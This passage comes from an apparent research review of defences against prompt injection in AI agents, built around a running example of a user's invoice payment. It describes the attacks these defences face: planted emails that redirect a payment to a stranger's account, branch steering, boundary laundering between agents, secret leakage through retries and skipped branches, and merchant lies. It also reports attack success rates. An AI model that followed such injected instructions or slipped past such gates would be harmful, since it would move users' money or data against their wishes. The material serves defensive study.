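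The second rule applies the same idea to the decision to act. Each call needs a permission that names the tool and sets limits such as an expiry time and a budget. A ledger records when the agent uses up the permission. Before the tool runs, the software computes a digest of the complete action and ties the permission to it, so the agent can't use the permission for a different action. If Ana's request produced a permission for one payment to the plumber, the agent would have no permission left for a second payment, even one to a saved payee.

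Case B again depends on what the trusted code checks before it releases the account number. If it checks only that the number is valid, X will pass.

CXI's largest test of code changes had 400 episodes, in which agents worked on software repositories:

| Outcome | Episodes |
|---|---|
| The agent completed the task safely | 231 |
| The software could not parse the model's output | 73 |
| The proposed change had no authorisation | 61 |
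| The authorised change ran but did not complete the task | 35 |

Santos-Grueiro observed no escapes, meaning unauthorised fields, changes or calls that reached a tool. There were also none among the actions CXI admitted in 720 AgentDojo episodes. Those episodes produced 199 safe completions, but they covered six test conditions, so 199 out of 720 isn't CXI's own completion rate.

The gate did have something to stop, since the models proposed an unauthorised value for a field in 196 of 300 cases in a separate adversarial test. An escape is a breach of the written policy, and the gate is ordinary code that enforces this policy. The absence of escapes is therefore good evidence that the gate works as designed, but much weaker evidence that a policy written for another company's tools would be right.

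### Influence through a branch that never runs

Labels can also fail because the software loses track of them. Garby and colleagues show how a program can leak a secret bank balance through an instruction that it skips. The same trick works for integrity. Suppose an agent follows this short program, in which both variables start with the label T:

```
hold = True
pay_again = True
if "reminder" in email: hold = False
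if hold: pay_again = False
if pay_again: pay(P, 480)
```

If the email contains the word "reminder", the third line changes hold to False and labels it U. The program then skips the assignment to pay_again on the fourth line. A simple tracker labels only the assignments that run, so pay_again keeps its label T along with its original value. The payment goes ahead as a trusted action, although a word in the email decided it.

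Garby and colleagues found this flaw in CaMeL, a defence in which a model writes a program before it reads any untrusted data. They also criticise FIDES, which by design does not track secrets through decisions that depend on data. Costa and colleagues reply that full noninterference would be too restrictive, because once an agent had used a tool that might read a secret, it essentially could not use any tool with publicly visible effects. The gap is narrower for integrity, because FIDES labels each call based on everything in the model's context when it chose that call.

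Garby and colleagues' solution is LLMbda, a small programming language in which every value has a label. Its interpreter stops a program when a decision based on more restricted data would alter a less restricted conversation. A similar rule would stop Ana's program at the third line. Garby and colleagues have a computer-checked proof that noninterference holds for every program in the language that endorses nothing, including programs that a model writes as it goes.

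The proof's one exception is that untrusted text may affect whether the program finishes. If a fraction d of runs don't finish with one version of an email, and d′ with another, the statistical distance between the two sets of visible results is at most (d + d′)/2. For fractions of 10% and 20%, the distance is at most 0.15. If every run finishes, the distance is zero.

### Who enforces the policy in FIDES?

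In FIDES's published algorithm, the program that runs the agent checks the policy before each tool call and stops the call if the check fails. A confused model can propose a bad payment or inspect a variable it should have left alone, but it cannot change the resulting label or skip the check. This contradicts Shim, Karim and colleagues (2026), who write in *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* that the language model performs all of FIDES's policy enforcement, so an attacker who confuses the model can get past it. They didn't include FIDES in their tests.

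The objection does apply to a policy that accepts typed answers, because a quarantined model chooses the answer and an attacker may influence the choice. It also applies in part to Shim and colleagues' own system, FlowSeal, which protects private data. Ordinary code intercepts every outgoing message, but a language model judges whether the content reveals a protected record. Their proof of confidentiality does not cover cases where this model is wrong.

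### When everything becomes untrusted

The most practical problem is that labels spread, which *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) calls label explosion. Nobody yet has a reliable way to follow one source through a language model, so the output has to carry the labels of all the inputs. This can greatly reduce how many tasks an agent completes. When Costa and colleagues added labels and checks but hid nothing, the share of banking tasks completed fell from 98.8% to 37.5%.

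FIDES keeps most of the text out of the context, and LLMbda lets a program read an email in a separate conversation and then discard it. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* suggests measuring how much information an output carries about each source, or removing inputs to see what changes. Either estimate would give narrower labels, but those labels would no longer be guarantees. Costa and colleagues mention a more cautious method, in which software identifies the messages that influenced a response and regenerates the response from those messages alone. The new response can have a narrower label because the model did not receive the rest.

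### Who assigns the labels?

Someone also has to decide what counts as trusted, and the software cannot detect their mistakes. One AgentDojo task is to change the user's password if the agent finds a suspicious transaction. In the FIDES tests, the software hid the transaction's description but showed the model the amount, which was labeled trusted. The model decided the amount was suspiciously high and changed the password. This broke no rule, but if the money was an incoming transfer, the sender had chosen the amount that prompted the change.

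Writing policies is also a lot of work. Santos-Grueiro's policies covered 149 fields across 24 kinds of action, and an audit initially found 18 problems, including approvals in natural language. He concludes that policies written independently would still need review.

A digital signature on an email can help with labelling, but *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* warns that a signature alone should not be enough to label the email as trusted. If Ana's software trusted everything from the plumber's verified address, a thief who got into the plumber's mailbox could send a false account number, and the software would label it as trusted.

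### Endorsing a false account number

The plumber can be paid automatically only if some rule allows the payment to use an account number from an email. Suppose the software endorses any valid account number and amount that the quarantined model extracts.

| Step | Honest invoice | Case B |
|---|---|---|
| The quarantined model extracts the number | P, labelled U | X, labelled U |
| The software checks that the number is valid | Passes | Passes |
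| The software endorses the number | P, labelled T | X, labelled T |
| The software joins the labels of the call, account and amount | T ⊔ T ⊔ T = T | T ⊔ T ⊔ T = T |
| Result | The plumber gets 480 euros | The stranger gets 480 euros |

The labels are the same at every step, so to tell the two payments apart, the software would have to compare the account number with something the stranger cannot influence, such as the account Ana used last time.

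Garby and colleagues built an agent in LLMbda and ran 1,296 attacks on AgentDojo's banking tasks, using three models. Only two attacks succeeded, both on the same task, in which the user asks the agent to read a file and pay as it instructs. The attacker had replaced the file's contents with a different payment request. Before reading the file, the agent had written a plan that endorsed whatever the file contained.

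The 1,296 runs include many easy cases, in which the agent's plan never used the tools the attacker needed. In the 423 harder runs, only the same two attacks succeeded. Without endorsement, the agent resists this attack too, but it completes fewer tasks. When Garby and colleagues removed endorsement, the share of tasks completed when there was no attack fell from 75% to 62.5% with one model and from 64.6% to 54.2% with another.

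### What a label proves about attribution

A label shows who could have influenced an action, but not who did. If the label on a payment lists only Ana and the plumber, and the software tracked everything correctly, then the stranger's email did not affect the payment. This could clear someone of blame. If the stranger is also on the list, their email may have caused the payment or made no difference.

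A short list also makes tracing easier. If the labels show that only two of forty emails could have influenced the account number, an investigator can test all four combinations of those two emails.

The list's reliability depends on the software that compiled it. PACT's automatic software got more than a fifth of origins wrong, which is too many for an investigator to rule someone out from the list alone.

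Endorsement can also remove evidence of outside influence. In case B, the final label is T, so an investigator could wrongly conclude that no outsider had influenced the payment. PACT avoids this by keeping a value's origins when it certifies the value and adding the name of the procedure that approved it. The investigator could then see that the stranger was a possible source of the account number, and which check approved it.

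## Can an agent be built so that only the user's request sets the plan?

The label on Ana's payment lists everyone who could have influenced it, and the list is long because her agent read her emails before deciding what to do. If the agent decided first and read the emails afterwards, the stranger could not have influenced the decision. Several research groups have built agents that work roughly this way, where the user's request determines the steps and text from other people can only supply values for them, such as an account number.

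### The dual-LLM pattern

*The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023) proposed splitting an assistant between two language models, an arrangement that FIDES later adopted. A privileged model takes the user's request and can call tools, but never sees untrusted content. A quarantined model reads that content but has no tools. An ordinary program, the controller, passes material between them and keeps it in named variables. If the user asks for a summary of their latest email, the privileged model refers to the email and the summary only by their variable names, and the controller shows the finished summary to the user.

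An email with an instruction to delete the inbox therefore reaches only a model that cannot delete anything. Willison allows one exception, for answers the controller can verify, such as a choice from a fixed list of categories.

Willison also called the proposal "pretty bad". It is complicated to build, a single leak of text to the privileged model defeats it, and an attacker can still trick users into pasting hostile text into their own requests.

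Debenedetti and colleagues described a further flaw in a 2025 Google DeepMind paper, *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*. In their example, a user asks an assistant to send Bob a document, and Bob's address is in some meeting notes. The privileged model plans the right steps, but the quarantined model has to find the address, and a sentence planted in the notes can make it return the attacker's address instead. Case B works the same way, with an account number in place of the address.

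### CaMeL and Ana's invoice

The system that Debenedetti and colleagues built to fix this is CaMeL, short for "capabilities for machine learning". As Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains, the privileged model turns the request into a program in a restricted form of Python. For Ana's request, the program might be:

```
emails = search_emails("plumber invoice")
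invoice = query_quarantined_llm(
    f"Find the account and amount on the plumber's invoice: {emails}",
    output_schema=Invoice)
pay(invoice.account, invoice.amount)
```

A custom interpreter runs the program and calls the tools. It gives every value a set of tags, called capabilities. According to *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026), these record where the value came from and who may read it. (They differ from Hardy's capabilities, which permitted an action to whoever held them.) When the program derives one value from another, the tags carry over, so the account number is still tagged as coming from the emails after the quarantined model extracts it.

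Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, a short Python function that checks the tool, its arguments and their tags, then allows or refuses the call.

Suppose Ana's search returns both the invoice and the stranger's email, and P is among her saved payees.

| | Honest invoice | Case A | Case B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quarantined model's answer | P, 480 | P, 480 | X, 480 |
| Call the program reaches | pay(P, 480) | pay(P, 480), once | pay(X, 480) |
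| Policy: any recipient | Plumber paid | Plumber paid | Stranger paid |
| Policy: no account numbers from emails | Refused | Refused | Refused |
| Policy: saved payees only | Plumber paid | Plumber paid | Refused |

The second payment in case A never happens under any policy, because the program contains only one payment. The stranger could try to make the quarantined model return X instead of P, but that would turn case A into case B. In case B the program is exactly what Ana wanted, and only the policy can protect her.

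Nikolaou and colleagues add a check before the program runs. Their software works out every path the program could take and tests each one against rules such as

AG( call_send_money ⇒ ¬(recipient_tainted ∨ amount_tainted) ).

AG means "at every point on every path", so the rule forbids any payment whose recipient or amount comes from an untrusted source. Ana's program breaks this rule, so the software would reject it before the agent opened any email. The software would also show the privileged model the path that broke the rule, so that the model could try again.

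### Attribution by construction

Write u for Ana's request, e for the descriptions of her tools and d for everything the tools later return. The privileged model writes the program π, and the interpreter runs it:

π = Plan(u, e)

actions = Run(π, d)

The stranger controls part of d, but d arrives only after the program π exists, so the email cannot change π. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) calls this property control-flow integrity. An agent has it if its actions stay within a plan determined by the user's instruction and other trusted information.

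This gives an investigator a kind of evidence that neither traces nor labels provide. They don't need to delete emails and rerun the model to find out whether the stranger added a payment, because they can look for the payment in the program. For the order pay(X, 480) in case B, the record would show:

| Part of the order | Where it came from | Who could have set it |
|---|---|---|
| The decision to make one payment | The program's last line | Ana, through the privileged model |
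| The account number | The quarantined model's answer | Anyone whose email the search returned |
| The amount | The quarantined model's answer | Anyone whose email the search returned |

To convince a bank that only the user's request set the plan, the provider could send the bank a hash of the program before the agent opens the inbox. The bank would still have to trust the interpreter, but an expert can inspect it because it is ordinary code.

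The evidence shows that the stranger did not write the steps, but it does not prove that Ana wanted them. The privileged model may have misunderstood her. The tool descriptions also influence the program, and Girrens and Wang (2026) point out in *SPA* that a malicious toolmaker could word a description to steer the planning.

A fixed program can also leave a lot for the data to decide. Peters-Gill and colleagues describe branch steering, in which untrusted data determines which of the program's existing branches runs. Loops create a similar problem. If Ana asks her agent to "pay whatever is due this month", the program might end like this:

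```
for bill in bills:
    pay(bill.account, bill.amount)
```

If the quarantined model counts the stranger's demand as a bill, the loop pays it. The second payment of case A then happens again, even though the program still comes from Ana's request. Attribution by construction would show that Ana asked the agent to pay her bills, but the emails determined how many bills there were.

The evidence is weaker still when a CaMeL program fails partway and the privileged model writes another. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) shows that an attacker could exploit these retries to extract a secret one bit at a time. Also, if an email caused the failure, the new program doesn't depend on trusted input alone. The check by Nikolaou and colleagues avoids this problem because any rewriting it prompts happens before the agent has read anything.

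### How well CaMeL works

Debenedetti and colleagues wrote that CaMeL "effectively solves" AgentDojo. Reruns by other researchers support this claim better for security than for usefulness. The table shows the share of tasks CaMeL completed when there was no attack.

| Rerun | Tasks | Policies off | Policies on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Garby and colleagues, GPT-5.2 | Banking | 66.7% | 37.5% |
| Garby and colleagues, MiMo-v2.5 | Banking | 70.8% | 37.5% |
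| Zhou and colleagues, four models | Slack | 62% to 81% | 19% to 29% |

In *SecureClaw* (2026), an adapted version of CaMeL completed 29 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks (30%). In tests by Peters-Gill and colleagues, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.5 completed 75% to 89% of the same tasks without any defence.

None of the 629 attacks in the *SecureClaw* run succeeded. In the banking reruns by Garby and colleagues, five attacks succeeded with the policies off and none with them on, though some of the runs did not finish. The fixed program itself prevents most of these attacks, because in 97 of the 144 pairings of a banking task with an attack, the attack needs a tool that a program written for the user's task would never call.

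Choi and colleagues ran a harder test, using false data. Their attack, agent data injection, disguises an attacker's text as reliable data from a tool. It succeeded 49.1% of the time against an undefended agent, 25.0% against CaMeL without policies, and 23.1% against CaMeL with its normal policies. The rate fell to zero only in a strict mode that also tracks how data influences which branch runs. They warn that complete policies are much harder to write for real systems than for a test.

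### When one agent instructs another

Suppose Ana's assistant passes the invoice to a separate payment agent, and both run CaMeL. The assistant's program might send the message "Pay this invoice:" followed by the text of the email. The payment agent treats the whole message as its user's request, so its privileged model reads the stranger's words as instructions.

Peters-Gill and colleagues call this boundary laundering, and they produced it with three CaMeL agents running on GPT-5.2. The user asked for a summary of job applicants to be sent to Julie on Slack. A planted database entry contained an instruction to also send the data to an outside email address. The first two agents followed their programs, but the summary carried the planted instruction into the third agent's instructions, and the third agent wrote a program that also sent the email.

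This would also mislead an investigator. The third agent's log shows a program that follows its user's request, so attribution by construction would trace the attacker's step to the user. The researchers prove that in any system that has at least two agents in a hierarchy, has a tool that returns untrusted text, and allows agents to pass results along freely, some user request will let that text influence another agent's plan.

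The proposed remedy, multi-CaMeL, splits each message between agents into an instruction and a set of variables. The receiving agent's privileged model gets only the instruction, and the interpreter must refuse any instruction that depends on a tool's output. The table shows how often attacks succeeded when no policies were in use, with 949 attacks per cell.

| Model | No defence | CaMeL in each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
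|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Every attack that got past CaMeL in individual agents used boundary laundering. No attack succeeded against GPT-5.5 even without a defence, but this was due more to the attacks not being adaptive than to the model's resistance.

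On a separate benchmark of industrial maintenance tasks, running CaMeL in each agent reduced the share of tasks completed by an average of 21.6 percentage points, and multi-CaMeL reduced it by another 3.2. For the two strongest models, the losses were 13.4 points and a further 0.85. Multi-CaMeL also has the same gap that Garby and colleagues found in CaMeL's tracking of skipped branches, so the current code may miss some instructions that depend on a tool's output.

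### Letting the agent plan after it has read

A program written before the agent reads anything can't respond to surprises. If the plumber's email says the invoice is on a website, Ana's program has no step for visiting the website. Peters-Gill and colleagues found that most of the ordinary tasks CaMeL failed were of this kind.

They also saw that when an agent could not find records for the requested dates, it sometimes returned records for nearby dates, and the program that had called it used them anyway. In the same way, Ana's program could pay last month's invoice if this month's had not arrived. Ana would not have asked for that payment, even though no outsider caused it.

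Zhou and colleagues let agents plan as they go. In their approach, Language-Based Agent Control, an agent writes programs in Haskell, a language whose type system can restrict what a program does. A program runs only if it passes the type checker. The program can start more agents, which read data and write their own programs under the same or tighter restrictions.

Types can also control where a value comes from. The researchers built a bibliography tool that accepts only entries of a type called Trusted Bib, which an agent can obtain only from a database of computer science papers. None of the 925 citations produced this way had invented details, compared with 19 of 1,002 from an ordinary agent. A payment tool could similarly require a "trusted account" type, which an agent could obtain only from Ana's saved payees.

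In CaMeL, the model that reads untrusted text has no tools. In this design it may use tools, but labels limit which ones. The design's policy for Slack tasks applies Biba's low-water mark to each agent's privileges. After opening the stranger's email, Ana's agent might still be able to search for another message but could not pay anyone.

With these policies on, the agents completed 8 to 10 of the 21 Slack tasks, depending on the model, while CaMeL completed 4 to 6. Their total running time was about three times CaMeL's. All the models resisted every standard attack even without policies, so Zhou and colleagues built a harsher test in which any agent that read an injected instruction received it as its only prompt. In this test, up to 42% of attacks succeeded without policies, and none of the 735 attacks on each model succeeded with them.

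Attribution is weaker once an agent has read a stranger's email, because the stranger may have chosen the agent's next step. An investigator can say only that the policy allowed that step after the agent read the email.

### Remembering an invoice from yesterday

CaMeL plans one request at a time, but people expect an agent to remember earlier ones. Girrens and Wang give an example close to Ana's. On Monday a user asks an agent to find an invoice and keep the details, and on Tuesday asks it to pay "the invoice we discussed yesterday". If the agent shows its planner the stored invoice on Tuesday, a command hidden in the invoice can take effect then.

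The SPA system stores each result as a value, its security label and a description. The planner receives only the description, which it wrote from trusted information. For example, the description might identify the item as a plumber's invoice from Monday's request. The planner can then plan to retrieve and pay the invoice without access to its contents. The system retrieves the value, with its original label, only when the plan runs.

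SPA is stricter than CaMeL in other ways. Its planner writes one complete plan per request in a small language with six kinds of step. Software checks the labels along every branch before any tool runs, and if the check fails, the request fails. The planner gets no explanation and no second attempt, so the data can't influence a rewrite.

An optional mode also hides the tool descriptions, so a malicious toolmaker can't steer the plan. The planner invents the tools it needs, and other software tries to match them to real ones. In about 75% of runs on AgentDojo, the software could not find a match.

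| SPA, with tool descriptions visible | Tasks completed without an attack | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Single requests, no label checks | 53.0% | 0.4% |
| Single requests, label checks | 29.0% | 0% |
| Linked requests, no label checks | 62.5% | 0.3% |
| Linked requests, label checks | 35.3% | 0.2% |

The planner could usually find stored values even when they were hidden from it. When an earlier result was available, the planner retrieved it 95.4% of the time without label checks and 89.9% with them. Most of the lost usefulness came from the checks, which typically rejected plans that passed untrusted data to a sensitive tool. Ana's Tuesday payment would fail for this reason, even if the invoice was legitimate.

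The attack success rates are limited evidence about memory, because Girrens and Wang used an attack that they describe as a weak test of delayed injection. When they showed the planner the stored values, the rate rose only from 0.3% to 0.6%.

For an investigator, SPA extends attribution by construction across several days. The decision to pay would come from Tuesday's request and the description from Monday's, and the account number would still be labeled as text from an email.

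### Masking parts of a web page

An agent that uses websites can't plan without seeing the page, because it needs to know where to click. *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* (Nikolić, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which the site's owner marks the regions that hold other people's content, such as reviews and comments. Software covers these regions with placeholders before the agent sees the page. The agent can then look, click and change its plan as usual.

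If the agent needs information from a covered region, it queries a quarantined model, which can return only a true-or-false value, a number, a date or a choice from a list. The agent can receive other text only if the user approves it.

On ten purpose-built websites, masking barely changed the share of tasks completed, but tasks cost 1.05 to 1.84 times as much. No attack succeeded in a separate security test. Labelling a real site by hand took 15 to 30 rules. A language model can also work out the labels from the page's structure without reading its text, but in tests it missed 5.8% of the untrusted groups of elements on Booking.com and 8.5% on GitLab. A missed group exposes the agent to whatever it contains, so the security guarantee holds only when every label is right.

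Masking also depends on the site owner being honest. A shop's own product descriptions count as trusted, so a merchant can still mislead the agent by falsely claiming that the cheaper shoe has been discontinued, as in the attacks on AP2. A marketplace could mark its sellers' listings as untrusted, but then the agent would have to shop using only numbers and yes-or-no answers, which can also be false. For example, the quarantined model could return the wrong account number if the number consisted only of digits.

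The plan now depends on the user and on the owner of every site the agent visits. If the label was right, an investigator could rule out a reviewer as the source of a step, but could not rule out the shop.

### "Do what this email asks"

Sometimes the user wants the data to set the plan. One AgentDojo task asks the agent to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. When Garby and colleagues ran CaMeL on this task without policies, the privileged model wrote a program with a branch for every tool, and the file's text determined which branch ran. Two attacks succeeded through such programs. The program depended only on the user's request, as CaMeL requires, but the attacker could choose any action the user's tools allowed.

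Debenedetti and colleagues treat payments directed by a document as outside the threats CaMeL is meant to stop. But *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* argues that users often give vague instructions and expect an agent to fill in the details from what it finds, and that the source of an instruction is hard to establish once the agent has found it. A defence that excludes such requests therefore excludes much of what people want agents to do.

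If Ana tells her agent to follow the instructions in an email, she authorises the actions, but the email's writer chooses them. An accurate record would name that writer as the source of the instructions. If a provider recorded only the program, Ana would appear to have written instructions she may never have read.

### Policies and running costs

Someone has to write the policies that protect Ana in case B. *Beyond Instruction Override* (2026) reports a test of CaMeL on new tasks, for which the researchers wrote policies for their own set of actions and assigned trust labels to each field of each tool's results. Peters-Gill and colleagues used no policies, partly because any choice would have been arbitrary and affected the results. Willison doubts that ordinary users can write such policies, and admits to struggling with the access rules of a commercial cloud service after two decades of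 work in security.

CaMeL is also slower than an ordinary agent. *ToolFence* (2026) attributes this to the time spent writing programs, interpreting them, rewriting those that fail and calling the quarantined model. The quarantined model can be small, because extracting a number is easier than planning. Willison notes that it could run on the user's own computer, so the company supplying the privileged model would never see the emails.

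### Use in products

The results for CaMeL, Language-Based Agent Control, SPA and masking come from research code running on benchmarks or test websites, so they don't show that any of these designs is in commercial use. Google has adopted a related idea for Chrome's browsing agents, in an architecture it published in December 2025. According to Nikolić and colleagues, a trusted model isolated from web content vets each action the agent proposes. Chrome also limits the agent to sites relevant to the user's task and doesn't show it content embedded from unrelated sites.

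Chrome's approach and CaMeL's protect different stages. In Chrome, the agent that proposes actions still reads web pages, so a page can influence the plan. The isolated model can only check each action after the agent proposes it. Its approval of a payment is evidence that the payment seemed to fit the user's task, but not that the user's request prompted it.

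## Can the action be checked against what the user approved?

When an agent is ready to pay, its order specifies an exact amount and account. Software can compare the order with what the user signed earlier, or show it to the user and ask for approval. Both checks happen after the agent has decided on the payment, so they don't depend on whether it planned in advance, as in CaMeL, or read emails before deciding.

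### Comparing a purchase with the signed intent

Louck, Dvir and Stulman, who attacked AP2 through merchants' product text, also built a defence called A-VIP (AP2 Verified-Intent Protection). A-VIP, described in *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision*, treats the user's signed intent as a limited permission and checks each step towards payment against it.

Vault Whisper worked because the agent could look up any email address in the wallet. Under A-VIP, the agent can identify the user only by sending the number of its login session, and the server works out whose session it is. The server returns a token that works once, before a set time, for one cart and one merchant. Louck and colleagues used a model checker, a program that explores every state of a simplified system, to confirm that neither the agent nor the merchant ever sees the account identifier. A wallet could also stop the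 leak by refusing lookups for anyone except the logged-in user, but someone could still reuse a payment reference with another cart.

The cart gets a check of its own. When the agent displays products, the software records each product's identifier, price and currency. It later accepts the signed cart only if:

- every line matches a recorded product and price
- the quantity is no higher than the signed intent allows
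- the currency is one that the agent displayed
- the total equals the sum of the lines.

The payment must also go to the merchant that displayed the product. Tax, delivery and discounts can pass as separate lines. These comparisons use only arithmetic and identifiers, so a merchant gains nothing by rewording a description. A-VIP also includes a scanner that looks for instructions in product text, but language models that were given the scanner's verdict and allowed to try again got 79% of the cart-altering instructions past it by rewording them.

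A cart can be accurate even when the agent acted on a false fact. Louck and colleagues ran the cart checks on 68 carts from successful Selection Whisper attacks, and the checks rejected none of them. Each cart contained a real product at its displayed price, so there was no discrepancy to find.

The remaining clue is the price. If the intent has no budget, A-VIP asks the user to confirm any product that costs more than the cheapest one meeting the request. This rule necessarily flagged all 68 carts, because the merchant had promoted the more expensive product each time. The researchers also tried 24 honest requests for which the more expensive product was the right choice. The rule interrupted all 16 that stated no budget and none of the 8 that did.

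Louck and colleagues conclude that a budget removes the interruptions without weakening the protection. This is hard to reconcile with the rule. Suppose Ana allows up to 150 euros for shoes, and a merchant's lie leads her agent to choose a 140-euro pair over a 90-euro one. The cart is within her budget, so the software doesn't prompt her to confirm. Elsewhere the paper requires confirmation for purchases under a generous budget, but then honest buyers with a budget would face the interruptions too. The rule also fails to catch a merchant who promotes the cheapest product, or who bundles an unwanted accessory into a single listing.

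### What AP2's own limits catch

AP2 lets a mandate list the allowed payees and set a range for the amount. The protocol's sample agent for purchases made while the user is absent fills in these limits. Louck and colleagues attacked a different agent, which does not fill them in, but they applied the limits to the results of their false-claim attacks on 27 models.

| Result of the false claim | Cases | What AP2's limits did |
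|---|---|---|
| Payment sent to another recipient | 634 | The payee list rejected all of them |
| Price raised from $349 to $401.35 | 534 | A ceiling at the requested price rejected all of them |
| Unrequested item added, total unchanged | 597 | Missed all of them |
| More expensive product promoted | 567 | A tight ceiling rejected all of them, a generous one did not |

A-VIP's cart check catches the added items because the agent never displayed them. For the last row, a user has to know roughly what the right product costs before the agent searches for it.

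Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026), in *Approve What, Exactly?*, tested the same limits and found two further gaps, both in how developers might use them. The first is that AP2 counts several payments against one budget only if the developer's software keeps a running total. Without that total, both 480-euro payments in case A would pass under a 500-euro budget with no payee list. The second gap is that AP2 checks the payee's identifier, but its sample approval screen shows the payee's name, which the merchant chooses, so two different payees can look the same to the person approving the payment.

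### What you see is what you sign

Anyone who approves an order on a screen has to trust the screen, as Ellison and Schneier's Alice did. Engineers call the property she needed "what you see is what you sign".

Taken literally, nobody can have it. Lioy, Ramunno and colleagues, in *Motivations for a theoretical approach to WYSIWYS*, point out that a signer never sees the bits that make up a document, only one presentation of them. They propose a weaker requirement,

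F_S(doc) ≡ F_V(doc),

where F_S is the process that turns the document into something the signer can read, F_V is the same for the person verifying it, and ≡ means that the two results have the same meaning. The two need not look alike, just as an order sent by fax is still valid if the copy is faint but complete. The requirement has to hold for any verifier, on any computer, at any later time. In Ana's case, the payment order that she approves on her phone must mean the same to her as it does to her bank.

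The 2025 theft from Bybit, a cryptocurrency exchange, shows what can happen when nobody checks an action against what the signers meant to approve. Bybit kept funds in a wallet that needed approval from several people. According to Trail of Bits' *How Threat Modeling Could Have Prevented the $1.5B Bybit Hack* (2025), attackers altered the web interface that all the signers used. The signers thought they were authorising routine transactions, but their genuine signatures approved replacing the wallet's code with the attackers' own. Trail of Bits holds that the signers could not see what they were signing. Communications of the ACM's *Behind the Bybit Crypto Theft* partly blames them for not checking the full details on their hardware device.

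A passkey has the same weakness. It is a private key that stays on the user's phone or another device and replaces a password. The website sends a challenge, normally a random value, and the device signs it together with the website's address. A login signature only has to show that the key is present now, so the challenge contains nothing worth reading and the device doesn't display it. WebAuthn, the standard behind passkeys, had an extension for showing text to the user. A participant in the mailing list thread *Improved version of extension for Transaction Confirmation* understood that browser makers left it out partly because they did not want to show a website's text in the browser's own interface. The participant's team had put a display on its authenticator instead.

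A developer can put the digest of a payment order in the challenge so that the passkey's signature covers the order, but the user still sees only what the web page shows. W3C's *Secure Payment Confirmation*, a standard for online payments, has the browser show the payment terms in its own dialog. The user's device signs details such as the merchant's web address, the amount and the currency. W3C describes this as a "user consent layer" on top of WebAuthn.

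### Signing the exact effect

Kodathala and colleagues adapt the idea to agents in a system called ASU (Agent Step-Up). The agent is the party most likely to misdescribe the action, so it has no part in writing the description:

1. The agent sends its proposed tool call to a gateway, a program on a separate computer that the agent can't control.
2. The gateway rewrites the call in a standard form, Δ, which lists the tool, every argument and every recipient. It then computes the digest h = SHA256(Δ).
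3. The gateway builds an approval card from Δ and shows it on the user's phone. Any explanation from the agent appears in a box marked as untrusted.
4. If the user approves, the phone signs a challenge c = SHA256(label, h, approval number, nonce, g). The nonce is a value used only once, and g is the digest of any standing permission the user grants at the same time.
5. The gateway carries out the stored Δ, once. If the agent has meanwhile sent different arguments, the gateway refuses.

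European payment rules already require something similar from banks, whose approval codes must be tied to the amount and payee that the customer sees.

One test shows why the source of the description matters. A user asks an agent to email a report to their boss, and the compromised agent adds a blind copy to the attacker. The agent's description of the action leaves out the blind copy, while ASU's card lists both recipients in its title. Kodathala and colleagues showed each version to 15 language models, since some products already use a model as the approver. All 15 approved the email when shown the agent's description and refused it when shown the card.

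Across all 23 attacks, the models refused 30% when shown the agent's description and 98% when shown the card. They also refused 16% of harmless requests when shown the card, but none when shown the description. Placeholder text in the test emails, which appeared only on the card, caused most of these refusals of harmless requests. Without the refusals it caused, the rate would have been about 2%.

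The researchers also replayed attacks from AgentDojo with simulated users. The agent requested the attacker's action while claiming to do what the user had asked.

| Simulated user | Attacks that succeeded with the agent's description | With ASU's card | With ASU's card, agent's explanation removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compares what is shown with the task | 54% | 3% | – |
| Believes the agent's explanation whenever it appears | 54% | 54% | 5% |

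An accurate card does not help a user who reads the wrong part of it. Tying the approval to the effect is the more dependable half of the design. Attackers who changed the arguments after the user had approved succeeded every time when the approval did not name the exact action, but never succeeded against ASU.

Kodathala and colleagues proved ASU's main properties with Tamarin, a program for analysing security protocols. The proofs rest on three assumptions, and Tamarin found an attack when the researchers dropped any one of them:

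- The user decides from the trusted part of the card.
- Only the owner of the phone can register the user's first passkey.
- The page that operates the passkey shows the card that matches the challenge.

If the last assumption fails, a valid signature still proves that Ana's key signed the payment to X, but it no longer proves that Ana saw the payment. This is again the gap between key-holder non-repudiation and intent non-repudiation.

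Showing the approval card on a phone made no measurable difference compared with showing it on the agent's computer. But the simulated attackers never took over that computer's display, which is the main danger a separate phone protects against. The phone also produces a signature that a bank can check. Kodathala and colleagues examined ten programs that developers use to run agents and found none that produces an approval record an outsider could verify. In four of the eight cases they could test, someone could change the action after the user had approved it.

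### The Verifiable Action Card

Agents that work in a web browser face another problem, because the page supplies the labels. *The Verifiable Action Card* (Irshad, Mughees and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a button labelled "Save draft" that transfers the user's money to a criminal's account. A confirmation prompt based on that label would ask the user whether to save a draft.

The software reads the recipient, amount and destination site from the form behind the button and ignores the button's label. The browser shows these details on a card in its own frame, where the page can't alter them, with "Deny" as the default. When the request leaves the browser, the software compares the recipient and amount with those the user approved, and stops the request if either has changed. This can prevent a bad payment, but a bank has nothing to verify because the card doesn't ask for a signature.

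The card also shows a warning of higher risk if the recipient or amount does not appear in the user's instruction, or if the user asked only for information and the agent is about to submit something. In tests on five open models, attacks succeeded 78% of the time without any confirmation, 72% with a confirmation based on the page's label, and never with the card. The agents completed 78% of legitimate tasks with the card and 80% without any confirmation.

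No people took part; a script stood in for the user and refused every action that carried a higher-risk warning. The zero therefore shows that the card responded to each attack that reached it by either giving a warning or stopping the altered request afterwards. It does not show that a person would have heeded the warning.

The script would also have left Ana's plumber unpaid. Her request contained no account number, so the card's rule makes account P as suspicious as account X. Irshad and colleagues report that the card blocked none of the legitimate tasks, but in those tasks either the user had named the recipient or the form stayed on the same site.

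### What people do with approval requests

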